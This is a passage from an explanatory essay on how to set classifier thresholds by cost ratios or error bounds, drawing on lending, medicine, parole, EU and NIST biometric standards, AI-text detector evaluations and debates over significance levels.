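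### Parole and medicine

Lenders can at least start from their financial records. A parole board has no similar records to show how bad it is to release someone who then commits a murder, or to keep in prison someone who would have committed no further crimes. Richard Berk, a statistician who has built risk forecasts for probation and parole agencies, asks the officials who will use a forecast how many times worse one mistake is than the other, then builds the model to match that ratio. The ratio is openly a policy choice, and people outside the agency can argue with it.

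Berk usually checks the result by counting mistakes. At a ratio of 5 to 1, the model should wrongly flag about five people for each dangerous person it misses. This ratio of mistakes is easy to explain to officials, but it is not quite the same as the cost ratio that decides individual cases. In the lending example, the lender refuses five repayers for each defaulter it approves at a threshold of about 0.81. A lender minimising cost would choose that threshold at a cost ratio of about 6.1, because the cost ratio depends on the trade-off between the two mistakes at the threshold, not on their totals. The gap is modest here but can be larger elsewhere.

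It is also unclear whose costs officials have in mind when they name a ratio. Prisoners and their families would probably name a lower one, and people who live near released prisoners might name a higher one.

In medicine, Li and colleagues call it "ethically impossible" to specify the cost of telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. Many doctors feel this way, but that is not a reason to have no cost ratio, because any cut-off implies one. A clinic that sends patients for a biopsy when their risk of cancer is above 2% acts as if a missed cancer were 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if it never states that ratio.

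The main difficulty is agreeing on what to count as a cost. A missed cancer may shorten a patient's life by years or, if the tumour grows slowly, do no harm. An unnecessary biopsy brings pain, anxiety and some risk, and it takes up an appointment that another patient needed. Lombardo and colleagues list health risks and scarce treatments among the costs that a medical classifier may have to include. These costs have no common unit, and patients would weigh them differently.

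Mistakes are harder to weigh when there are more than two classes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, sort patients into severe, moderate and healthy. Three classes allow six kinds of mistake, so someone has to supply five relative weights instead of one. They give the difficulty of choosing such weights as one reason to bound the rates of the errors that matter most, such as classifying a severe case as moderate or healthy.

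### How researchers choose costs

Li and colleagues reviewed where the costs in cost-sensitive research come from. In some studies, on heart disease, customer credit and recovery from head injuries, experts supplied the costs. In others, including several on medical diagnosis and one each on food safety and climate prediction, researchers picked one or more sets of costs arbitrarily. Li and colleagues believe that researchers usually pick costs arbitrarily, though they give examples and not a count.

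Arbitrary costs do little harm in a paper that compares two algorithms, particularly if the researchers try several sets. They become a problem when somebody deploys the classifier with the same costs.

Other researchers choose the costs that maximise some measure of accuracy. One group that Li and colleagues cite picked the costs with the highest F1, the score that balances missed cases against false alarms, in several medical problems. Maximising F1 still implies a choice of costs, but a less visible one. In the worked example, the threshold with the best F1 for detecting defaulters is about 0.31, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 2.3. If the model improves so that repayers' scores follow N(3,1), the ratio falls to 1.4, and neither ratio is based on what a default costs.

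A related shortcut takes the costs from the model's own predictions. Some performance measures average a classifier's losses over many cut-offs and use the predicted probabilities to weight each cut-off. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) objects that a model learns how likely an outcome is, which is no evidence of how bad it would be. If the model is calibrated, its average prediction equals the base rate, so this procedure treats rare outcomes as if they did little harm, although they are often the more harmful ones.

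### Asking for a range, or for a comparison

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* recommends asking experts for plausible limits on the cost ratio instead of a single value. If a lender's managers agree only that the ratio lies between 5 and 15, they should approve every applicant with a default risk below 6.25% and refuse everyone above 16.7%. In the worked example, that decides 869 of 1,000 applicants. The managers need to discuss only the other 131, about 13 of whom would default.

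A range of cost ratios can also be enough to choose a model. *Evaluating and Timing Predictive Data Mining Models Using Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Sinha and May, 2004) compared five methods on two credit problems over a range of cost ratios and class proportions. Logistic regression and neural networks did best under most conditions, while decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods had higher costs. A lender could therefore have ruled out the weaker methods before knowing its exact cost ratio, but would still have needed a ratio to set the threshold.

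If the range is wide, the lender can narrow it by asking people to compare outcomes, which many find easier than naming a number. Each question offers two classifiers, described by their mistakes per 1,000 applicants:

1. Option A approves 24 defaulters and refuses 88 repayers, and option B approves 16 and refuses 143. Someone who prefers B thinks it worth refusing 55 more repayers to keep out 8 more defaulters, so that person's ratio is at least about 7.
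2. Option C approves 2 defaulters and refuses 450 repayers. Someone who prefers B to C is unwilling to refuse 307 more repayers to keep out about 14 more defaulters, which puts the ratio below about 23.
3. Option D approves 10 defaulters and refuses 213 repayers. Choosing between B and D shows whether the ratio is above or below 12.

Each answer narrows the range, and a few more questions would be enough for most purposes. The method assumes that people have a stable ratio to discover. They may answer differently if the question describes the refused applicants as "16% of good customers" instead of "143 people". Their ratio may also change as defaults add up, because a lender can absorb the first few more easily than the ones that threaten its survival. The ratio also depends on who is asked. A credit committee and a group of refused applicants could both answer consistently and arrive at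 very different ratios.

### Deriving a cost for each case

In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann try to do without a stated price. Their idea is that a mistake on a clear case is worse than one on a borderline case, and that existing data often show which cases are clear. They offer three sources of costs:

- If several people have labelled a case, the cost is the size of ln[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)]. A unanimous vote of 10 to 0 gives 2.4 and a vote of 6 to 4 gives 0.34, so a mistake on the first case counts seven times as much.
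- If the label comes from a measurement, the cost is the distance from the cut-off. With high blood pressure defined as 130 or more, a patient at 150 counts ten times as much as one at 132.
- If only one person has labelled the case, that person can rate it on a scale, and the cost is the distance from the midpoint.

The cost-weighted error is the total cost of the mistakes divided by the total cost of getting every case wrong. A model for detecting toxic comments got 5.3% of comments wrong, but its cost-weighted error was 1.8%, because most of its mistakes were on comments that the human raters disagreed about. For high blood pressure, the figures were 21.7% and 14.8%. Using the costs in training as well did not consistently help on the real datasets.

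The method assumes that disagreement is a sign of low stakes, which may not be true. Doctors can disagree about a scan even when a wrong answer would be fatal. Kang and Mussmann warn that low agreement may also reflect the raters' unfamiliarity with a minority group, whose cases would then be given less weight. The scale of the costs is also partly a matter of choice. A different formula for turning votes into costs lowered the cost-weighted error on toxic comments from 1.8% to 0.9%. Ratings by a language model were a poor substitute for ratings by several people, since the costs derived from the two had a correlation of only 0.09 on the toxic comments.

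A more basic limitation for asymmetric decisions is that the formula ranks cases within each class but does not compare the two kinds of mistake. It assigns the same cost to misclassifying a harmless comment as to misclassifying a toxic one if the vote on each was 10 to 0. A lender could use the same approach to count approving a borrower who never paid anything as a worse mistake than approving one who fell just over 90 days behind. The lender would still have to decide how many refusals of borrowers who would have repaid are as bad as each of these mistakes.

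## What happens if the stated costs are wrong?

Suppose that, in the worked example, approving one defaulter is really as bad as refusing ten repayers, but the lender sets its threshold with a different cost ratio. The table shows the results per 1,000 applicants, with each mistake counted at its true cost.

| Ratio the lender states | Type I error | Type II error | True cost of mistakes | Excess over the minimum |
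|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 4.0% | 438 | 46% |
| 5 | 24% | 9.8% | 328 | 9% |
| 10 (correct) | 14.6% | 17.2% | 301 | – |
| 20 | 8.1% | 27.4% | 327 | 9% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 44% | 431 | 43% |

A cost ratio that is wrong by a factor of two, in either direction, raises the total cost by only about 9%. Suppose the true ratio is 10, meaning that keeping out one defaulter is worth refusing 10 repayers. A lender who uses a ratio of 20 instead keeps out 6.5 more defaulters but refuses 92 more repayers. Keeping out those defaulters is worth only 65 refusals, so the net loss equals 27 refusals. Near the best threshold, the gains and losses from a small shift almost cancel, so the total cost changes little.

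The error rates are more sensitive to the stated cost ratio than total cost is. As the stated ratio rises from 5 to 20, the type I error rate falls from 24% to 8.1%, and the number of repayers refused rises from 88 to 247. A rough ratio may therefore be good enough for a finance director who cares about total cost, but not for a manager who is responsible for the share of would-be defaulters approved.

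A weaker score widens the gap between the effect on total cost and the effect on the type I error. If repayers' scores follow N(1,1) instead of N(2,1), stating a cost ratio of 5 or 20 raises the total cost by 12% to 13%, while the type I error can range from 10% to 53%.

### Setting a threshold from a range of costs

If the lender knows only that the ratio lies between 5 and 20, stating one end when the truth is the other raises the cost by nearly 40%. Stating 10 limits the excess to about 9.5% at either end, while stating the midpoint, 12.5, could raise the cost by up to 17%. But a lender that thinks every ratio in the range equally likely would minimize its expected cost by stating 12.5, because total cost rises linearly with the cost of a default, so only the average ratio matters.

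*Learning with Cost Intervals* (2010) presents CISVM, a method that trains a support vector machine on labelled cases and an interval of possible costs. In experiments, it did significantly better than ordinary cost-sensitive support vector machines trained on the lowest, average or highest cost. A second method, CODIS, also uses the distribution of costs, and could reduce risk by 60% more than a machine that treats the expected cost as the true one. That gain is surprising if the aim is only to minimise expected cost, so it probably depends on how the experiments measured risk or how the machines use costs in training.

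### Comparing models before the costs are known

A lender may also have to choose a scoring model now and settle its costs later. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, propose a chart for this purpose. With a and b as the costs of the two mistakes, the axes are

x = π·a / [π·a + (1 − π)·b]

y = x·e₁ + (1 − x)·e₂

The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the cost ratio. The vertical axis shows the expected cost as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong. A classifier's two error rates determine a straight line from e₂ on the left to e₁ on the right. In the worked example, a cost ratio of 10 corresponds to x = 0.53. Drawing a line for every threshold and keeping the lowest point at each x gives the model's cost curve.

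Drummond and Holte compared a full decision tree with a one-question tree, using Japanese credit data in which 44.5% of applications were labelled "approved". The two trees have the same expected cost at x = 0.445, where x is the weight on the approved class. With that class mix, x equals 0.445 when both mistakes cost the same. The one-question tree therefore has the lower expected cost if turning down a good application is the worse mistake, and the full tree does if accepting a bad one is worse.

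On the same chart, approving everyone gives the line y = x and refusing everyone gives y = 1 − x, so a model is worth using only where it lies below both. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier experiment that had tested decision trees at cost ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On one dataset, trees trained on oversampled data beat both blanket policies only for x between 0.28 and 0.75. At ratios of 5 and 10, which fall outside that range, a blanket policy would have had a lower expected cost than any of those trees.

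Adams and Hand proposed a related method, the LC index, in 1999. As Drummond and Holte describe it, the index shows which of two models has the lower cost at each cost ratio, but not by how much. Adams and Hand also ask experts for a rough probability distribution over the possible ratios, to judge how likely each model is to have the lower cost. Drummond and Holte apply the same kind of distribution to their own curves to get an expected cost, and argue that there is no need to discard the size of the difference.

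Neither method helps if the cases within a class change. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"*, says that cost curves work well when costs and class shares are unknown, but calls shifts within a class an unsolved problem. Such a shift would occur if a recession made people with previously safe profiles default.

### One number for all costs

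Banks often want a single number instead of a chart. The most common measure for retail scorecards in the UK and the EU is the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1, according to Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that the AUC is an incoherent measure of cost. If a user has a distribution of possible cost ratios and will choose the best threshold once the true ratio is known, the average cost over that distribution is a reasonable measure of a model. Hand proved that 1 − AUC is proportional to such an average, but the distribution depends on the model's own scores, because each threshold is weighted by the number of applicants who score there.

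In the worked example, half of the AUC's weight falls on cost ratios above about 51. If the model improves so that repayers' scores follow N(3,1), half of the weight falls on ratios above about 530. Anyone who compares the two models by AUC is therefore assuming that defaults are about ten times as serious under the better model.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of costs for every model. It is calculated from the scores and outcomes of past cases and a distribution for c = a/(a + b), and ranges from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. Hand recommends reporting it twice, once with the user's own distribution and once with a standard one, Beta(2,2), which is centred on equal costs. The standard version puts only 2.3% of its weight on cost ratios above 10, so a lender with a ratio of 10 would learn very little from it.

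Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, changed the standard distribution after hearing from researchers whose rare class made up as little as 0.03% of cases. The new distribution peaks where the cost ratio equals the number of common cases per rare case, which is 9 in the worked example. It therefore has the same drawback as balancing the training data.

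They also let an expert supply a best guess r for the ratio. With g = r/(1 + r), the distribution of c is then

Beta((k − 2)·g + 1, (k − 2)·(1 − g) + 1)

where a larger k expresses more certainty. At their default of k = 3, a guess of 10 still leaves a 29% chance that a default is less serious than a wrongful refusal. An expert with any confidence in the guess should choose a larger k.

The choice between AUC and H can change which model looks better. Hand fitted two simple models to a small set of bank customers. One used age, dependants and phone ownership, and had an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. The other used home value and regular outgoings, and had a higher AUC, 0.591, but a lower H, 0.035. The example hardly shows which model is better, because both are barely better than chance and Hand gives no margins of error.

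Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from assuming that the user sets the best threshold for every cost. They suppose that the user picks a random case and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If the two classes have equal weight and all values of c are equally likely, the expected loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4 for every model. Even a perfect model has a loss of 1/4, because a random threshold usually misclassifies some cases. The AUC is therefore coherent for a user who ignores costs when setting the threshold, but a lender who knows even a rough cost ratio has no reason to ignore it.

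Flach and colleagues' other objection is harder to dismiss. They show that the H-measure is a variation on the area under the cost curve, and they consider its Beta distribution no less arbitrary than counting all costs equally. Hand admits that the choice is arbitrary but thinks this is a smaller fault than judging each model by a different standard.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) also accept the AUC for comparing models when a lender doesn't yet know how many loans it can fund. A lender with money for exactly 300 loans per 1,000 applicants approves the 300 best, whatever their probability of default. When the number is unknown, the AUC averages over the possible numbers in the same way for every model. But it assumes the lender is equally likely to fund any share of applicants from 0% to 100%, which is seldom realistic.

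### Averaging over a limited range

Recent methods let the user restrict the range. Lombardo and colleagues define weighted accuracy, which is calculated from a classifier's counts of correct and wrong decisions and a cost ratio. It equals one minus the height of the classifier's line on Drummond and Holte's chart. If the ratio is uncertain, they average weighted accuracy over a distribution of c. For a narrow range, the value at the midpoint is close to the average, because the difference shrinks with the square of the range's width.

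Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, keep the cost ratio fixed and vary the base rate. They use a model's predicted probabilities to calculate a score, which is its average net benefit between the lowest and highest plausible base rates, measured in correctly detected cases. They tested this score on predictions of death in intensive care. The AUC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted probabilities for African American patients were badly calibrated, which the AUC does not measure. The sample was too small to generalise from. Flores and colleagues also tried letting the cost ratio vary, but the formulas became too unwieldy for practical use.

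Averaging over cost ratios can also make the choice of model depend on the units in which costs are measured. In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) compare decision curves and Brier curves, two charts that plot a model's performance against the probability cut-off. They prove that both charts favour the same model at any single cut-off but may disagree once the user adds up results across cut-offs, because decision curves hold the cost of a missed case constant, whereas Brier curves hold the sum of the two costs constant.

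Suppose a lender is comparing two models. If a default is 5 times as bad as a refusal, model A saves the equivalent of 20 refusals compared with model B. If a default is 20 times as bad, B saves the equivalent of 30 refusals compared with A. Adding the two cases in refusals puts B ahead by 10. But in defaults, A saves 4 in the first case and B saves 1.5 in the second, which puts A ahead by 2.5. Before adding the results, the lender has to decide whether it is uncertain about the harm of a default or the harm of a refusal.

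### When the bound is wrong

A lender who chooses a bound instead of a ratio can still make such mistakes. If the true ratio is 10, the cost in the worked example is lowest at a type I error rate of 14.6%. A 10% bound raises the cost by only 4%, but a 5% bound raises it by 25% and a 1% bound by 91%. A 1% bound sounds like a sensible round number, but it has the same effect as stating a ratio of 128, which few lenders would do when the true ratio is 10.

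A bound that was right can also become wrong. Suppose the lender sets it at the correct value, 14.6%, and the base rate (the share of applicants who would default) then rises from 10% to 30%. The threshold stays the same, so mistakes cost 39% more than necessary. A lender that had wrongly stated a cost ratio of 5 would pay only 9% too much, because its threshold rises with the base rate.

### Fixing a price or a quantity

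The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A planner can tell a firm how much to produce, or set a price and let the firm decide. The planner has to choose before learning the firm's costs, which the firm itself will know when it acts. Weitzman's approximate formula for the advantage of setting a price is

σ² × (C − B) / (2C²)

where σ² is the variance of the firm's marginal cost, C is how steeply that cost rises with output, and B is how steeply the marginal benefit falls. A price is better if C is larger than B, and a fixed quantity is better if B is larger.

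Weitzman wrote about economic planning, so applying his result to classifiers is only an analogy. In the analogy, the quantity is the number of defaulters kept out, and the cost of keeping them out is the number of repayers refused. Head office sets a cost ratio or an error bound before it knows how good next year's score will be. If every default does the same harm, B is zero and the ratio is better. If harm rises sharply beyond some point, the bound may be safer.

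Suppose repayers' scores next year are equally likely to follow N(1.5,1) or N(2.5,1), and 10% of applicants will still default. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 applicants, in units of one wrongful refusal, for the best single ratio and the best single bound.

| Harm from defaults | Best ratio | Best bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each default | 315 | 327 |
| 2 each for the first 15, then 50 each | 231 | 207 |

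In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the harm does not favour either a price or a quantity, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about the firm's costs, because neither adjusts to harm that nobody has measured. By analogy, not knowing how bad a default is does not by itself give a lender a reason to prefer a bound on the error rate.

The analogy is also imperfect for an error bound, because the type I error rate is a share of defaulters, not a count. In the second row of the table, the best bound is 15%, which lets through 15 defaulters per 1,000 applicants. If the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, the same bound lets through 45. A lender that mainly fears running out of capital would need to limit total losses instead.

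## How can policy settle where the bound lies?

The methods described so far find a threshold for any given bound, but someone has to choose the bound. Organisations can base it on a law or technical standard, the number of wrongful accusations they will tolerate, the track record of the process the classifier replaces, the number of cases their staff can review, or public deliberation.

### Laws and technical standards

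Biometric checks have unusually explicit bounds. A machine that compares a traveller's face with a stored picture can accept an impostor or reject the genuine person. Impostors are the priority class, so the type I error is the engineers' false match rate and the type II error is their false non-match rate.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (European Commission, 2019) sets limits for the Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors at the EU's external borders. Verification compares a traveller with one stored record, while identification searches the whole database.

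| Check | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, fingerprint | 0.05% | under 0.5% |
| Verification, face | 0.05% | under 1% |
| Identification, fingerprint | 0.1% | under 1.5% |
| Identification, face and fingerprint | 0.1% | under 1% |

The Commission limits both errors, so a supplier with a poor score cannot comply just by moving its threshold.

The wording of the identification limit confuses two error rates that are also confused in lending. The underlying EU regulation defines the false positive rate as the proportion of returned matches that belong to someone else, which resembles the default rate among approved loans. But the Commission has the operator measure it by removing a traveller's own record, running the search and counting any match as false, which gives a type I error rate. The two rates can differ widely. If only 1% of the travellers searched are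 already in the database and 0.1% of the other searches return a false match, about 9% of all returned matches are false.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for logging in to government services. They require biometric checks to have a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, but only recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. NIST reasons that a rejected user can often try again or log in another way, and it requires services to offer a non-biometric alternative. A refused borrower usually has no easy remedy, so the same reasoning would not justify an equally strict bound in lending.

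NIST applies the limit to every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect accuracy, and requires one fixed threshold for everyone. The group with the highest false match rate therefore determines the threshold, and the system rejects genuine users in the other groups more often than meeting the limit for those groups alone would require.

Policy must also specify the unit a bound applies to. NIST's applies to a single attempt, but a system may allow up to 50 consecutive failures before it disables biometric login, or 100 if it can detect fakes such as masks. If attempts were independent, an impostor with 50 tries would have roughly a 0.5% chance of success, fifty times the limit, but repeated attempts by one person are probably not independent. NIST also warns that the false match rate does not cover impostors who actively imitate the victim, and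 it allows biometrics only together with a physical device.

Neither standard derives its number from the harm a mistake causes. The Commission explains why accuracy matters at the border, but not why the limit is 0.05% instead of 0.01%. NIST's earlier limit was 1 in 1,000, and Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change to better technology and closer alignment with other standards. A limit based on what good products can achieve keeps out bad products, but it may be stricter or looser than the harm warrants.

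### Tolerance for wrongful accusation

A university that screens essays for AI-generated text will probably worry most about accusing honest students. The priority class is then human-written text, and the type I error is the share of it that the detector flags. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) propose that institutions set a "policy cap" on this error, which is the same as an error bound. The institution picks a cap, such as 0.5%, runs each detector on texts of known origin, and adjusts each threshold until the detector flags no more than that share of the human texts. It then compares how much AI text the detectors miss.

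This procedure suits commercial detectors, whose makers do not disclose their thresholds and whose scores have no common scale. A score of 0.7 may mean different things on two detectors, but a 0.5% cap means the same for both.

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source one trained to recognise output from the old GPT-2 model. They used 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 extracts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote 1,992 matching passages. The table shows the share of AI passages missed, from the model that was easiest to detect to the hardest.

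| Detector | Missed at a 0.5% cap | Missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero's failure to meet a 0.5% cap on false positives is weak evidence about how well it separates human from AI text. It flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Its scores apparently cluster at the extremes, so a threshold strict enough to get below 0.71% would flag nothing. A university could meet the cap by flagging a random 70% of the texts with top scores, which would miss about 30% of AI text, but few students would accept an accusation that depended on chance.

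The caps also lack a safety margin, because Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds and measured the errors on the same passages. At the 0.5% cap, Pangram flagged 0.50% of the human passages and OriginalityAI flagged 0.55%. To limit the chance that a detector's true error rate exceeds that cap to 5%, the umbrella algorithm would allow it to flag at most 4 of the 1,992 human passages.

Pangram can meet this stricter test. With its threshold at 0.1, it flagged only two human passages and missed between 0.5% and 1.4% of AI text. The guarantee holds only if Pangram's makers did not train it on these passages, which come from public datasets, and if future texts resemble them. None of the passages were student essays.

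Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram missed at most 5%. Such programs raise the type II error but don't push the type I error above its cap, because honest writers have no reason to use them. At a border, the people who try to deceive the system belong to the priority class, so they can push the type I error above its cap.

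### What changes for short texts?

A cap on the error rate across a whole collection can hide a higher rate in part of it. Half of the human passages are extracts from novels, which average nearly 1,000 words and are easy to classify. For each genre, Jabarian and Imas also set the threshold that maximised the share of AI text caught minus the share of human text flagged. At these thresholds, OriginalityAI flagged 0.25% of the novel extracts but 2.2% of the restaurant reviews.

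Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of fewer than 50 words, about 160 of them human-written, without applying a cap. Pangram flagged none of the human blog posts or news passages, 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews. GPTZero's rates ranged from 0% to 3.3%, and RoBERTa's from 29% to 49%. They left out OriginalityAI because it rejected some passages as too short.

The detectors also missed more AI text. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. These rates probably represent two and four passages out of nine, so they are very imprecise.

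A university that wanted a 0.5% cap for short answers could not guarantee it with this sample. Even if a detector flagged none of 160 human texts, its true error rate could be as high as 1.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. The university would need at least 598 human texts. Until it has them, it could exempt short answers from screening, or treat a flag as a reason to look at the student's drafts rather than grounds for an accusation.

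### The record of the old process

An institution that replaces human judgement with a classifier can require the classifier to do at least as well. Suppose that, in the worked example, loan officers used to approve 24% of would-be defaulters and refuse 20% of would-be repayers. If the lender uses the new score and sets the bound at 24%, it refuses only 9.8% of repayers. Lowering the bound to 12.3% raises that share to 20%, the same as the officers' rate. With any bound between the two, the lender makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the officers did.

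The record therefore gives a range without anyone stating a cost. It doesn't determine how to divide the improvement between the lender and its applicants, and the range is empty if the new score is no better than the officers. The lender also has only estimates of the officers' error rates. If the old process was unacceptable, slightly improving on it is a poor standard.

### Capacity for review

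Many institutions use a classifier to decide which cases staff should examine. Suppose a university can investigate 300 of 10,000 essays. If 100 are AI-generated and the detector catches them all, the staff have time for 200 false alarms, which corresponds to a type I error of about 2%. If 1,000 are AI-generated, the correct flags alone exceed the staff's capacity. The university therefore has to estimate the base rate before it can derive a bound from its staff's capacity.

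Capacity is also a poor reason to use the whole bound, because at 2%, two-thirds of the students under investigation would be innocent. Capacity works better as an upper limit on a bound justified on other grounds.

If an institution ignores capacity, its staff may abandon the check. Macdonald (2026) reports in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* that border authorities have had to switch off the Entry/Exit System when too many passengers arrive. If 1% of impostors arrive while it is off, and the system stops all but 0.05% of the others, about 1.05% of all impostors get past the biometric check, which is 21 times the official limit. Officers can still inspect passports while the system is off, but the biometric bound has little meaning then.

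### Public deliberation

The people who live with the mistakes can also help to choose the bound. Before the Commission adopted its limits for border checks, it got opinions from the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Smart Borders Committee, which represents member states. Travellers had no direct part. A university could more easily include the people affected by asking a panel of students and lecturers to choose the bound for its detector.

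The panel's answer may depend on how the university presents the options. A cap that allows 45 false accusations for every 9,000 honest essays sounds negligible when stated as 0.5%. If false flags were independent, a student who submitted 40 essays during a degree would have an 18% chance of at least one. To keep that chance at 1%, the university would need a cap of about 0.025% per essay, and nearly 12,000 human texts to guarantee that cap.

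A panel also needs members who could be harmed by either mistake. Honest students, for example, may worry about both false accusations and competing with classmates who cheat. A panel that considers only false accusations will tend to set a very strict cap on their rate, because it has no reason to choose a looser one.

### Can the four-fifths rule supply a bound?

Fan and colleagues say that policy can guide the choice of α, and cite US employment guidance. The best-known part of that guidance is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact.

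The rule compares groups and does not limit how many mistakes an employer makes overall. A lender that approved everyone would comply perfectly, even though its type I error would be 100%. In their supplement, Fan and colleagues therefore apply the rule to ε, the largest gap they allow between groups' refusal rates among people who would repay. For α, they use credit card delinquency rates, which measure something different from the type I error.

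Even for ε, the four-fifths rule is only a loose guide, because it limits the ratio between two groups' approval rates, while ε limits the difference. If a lender approves 90% of the repayers in one group, the rule allows a rate as low as 72% in the other, a gap of 18 percentage points. If it approves 30%, the rule allows a gap of only 6 points. Setting ε at 20 points would allow approval rates of 30% and 10%, a ratio of one-third.

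The rule also covers all applicants, whereas ε covers only those who would repay. Suppose 5% of one group and 30% of another would default, and the lender applies the worked example's threshold, t = 1, to both. It refuses 15.9% of the repayers in each group, so the gap is zero. But it approves 81% of the first group and 64% of the second, a ratio of 0.79, just under four-fifths.

The rule's legal future is uncertain as well. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines, and National Law Review reports that the agency's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. An institution that bases a tolerance on a legal rule needs another reason for that tolerance if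 the rule is withdrawn.

### Does a bound only hide a cost ratio?

The main objection to error bounds is that they leave the implied cost ratio unstated. Suppose a face verification system exactly meets the EU limits, scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and 1 in 1,000 travellers is an impostor. The implied ratio is about 15,000, which means that admitting one impostor counts as much as wrongly rejecting 15,000 genuine travellers. If 1 in 100 is an impostor, the ratio is about 1,500. Either ratio might be reasonable, since most rejected travellers only have to see an officer, but the Commission did not have to defend one.

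The philosopher Richard Rudner made the underlying argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

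The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A statistician who builds a credit model can follow this advice, but the lender has to approve or refuse each applicant, so Rudner's argument still applies to the lender.

The usual 5% significance level is a bound that people often apply without asking where it came from. The statistician Ronald Fisher popularised it in the 1920s, largely because it corresponds to a convenient cut-off of about two standard deviations. *Redefine Statistical Significance* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) proposed 0.5% for claims of new discoveries. At that level, a typical study would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

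Lakens and colleagues (2018) objected in *Justify Your Alpha* that a new universal significance level would repeat the old mistake. They want researchers to choose a level for each study and justify it before collecting data. The same advice applies to classifiers, because missing 5% of tumours does far more harm than missing 5% of spam.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, 2019) calculated what such a justification might look like for drug approval. The priority class is ineffective drugs, and the conventional bound on the probability of approving one is 2.5%. They used data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, then looked for the trial design with the lowest expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best bound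 was about 24% to 28%, so the conventional bound was far too strict. For prostate cancer the best bound was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the conventional bound was somewhat too lenient.

These results depend on assumptions that a regulator might reject. Isakov and colleagues assumed that a new drug was as likely to work as not before its trial. If most candidates for a disease do not work, the best bound is lower. A regulator might also worry that a looser bound would encourage companies to test weaker drugs. But the gap between 2.5% and 24% is so large that a single bound for every disease seems hard to defend on grounds of harm.

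### What can be said for bounds?

The objection shows that a bound needs a reason, but not that institutions would do better to announce a cost ratio. One advantage of a bound is that outsiders can check whether an institution complies with it. For border biometrics, the European Commission requires automated accuracy measurements at least once a month. The operator can create as many impostor cases as it needs for these measurements by comparing one person's fingerprint with other people's records.

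Checking a bound of 0.05% at 95% confidence takes at least 5,990 independent impostor comparisons, and checking NIST's 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 for each demographic group. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the border system, considers independent evaluation one of the most effective ways to check such requirements, but warns that capacity for it is limited. Lenders are harder to audit because defaults, unlike impostor comparisons, can't be produced for a test.

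An auditor can also check that a threshold matches a stated cost ratio, but this requires calibrated probabilities or a good estimate of the base rate. To check a bound on a commercial detector whose scores have no known meaning, the auditor needs only a sample of human texts. Neither audit can show that the institution chose the right bound or ratio.

A bound is also easier to explain. A student can understand a promise to flag fewer than 1 in 200 honest essays, but a student told that "a false accusation counts as much as 20 missed essays" is likely to dispute the number 20. The promise doesn't cover how much AI text goes undetected, so it is informative only if the university publishes both error rates.

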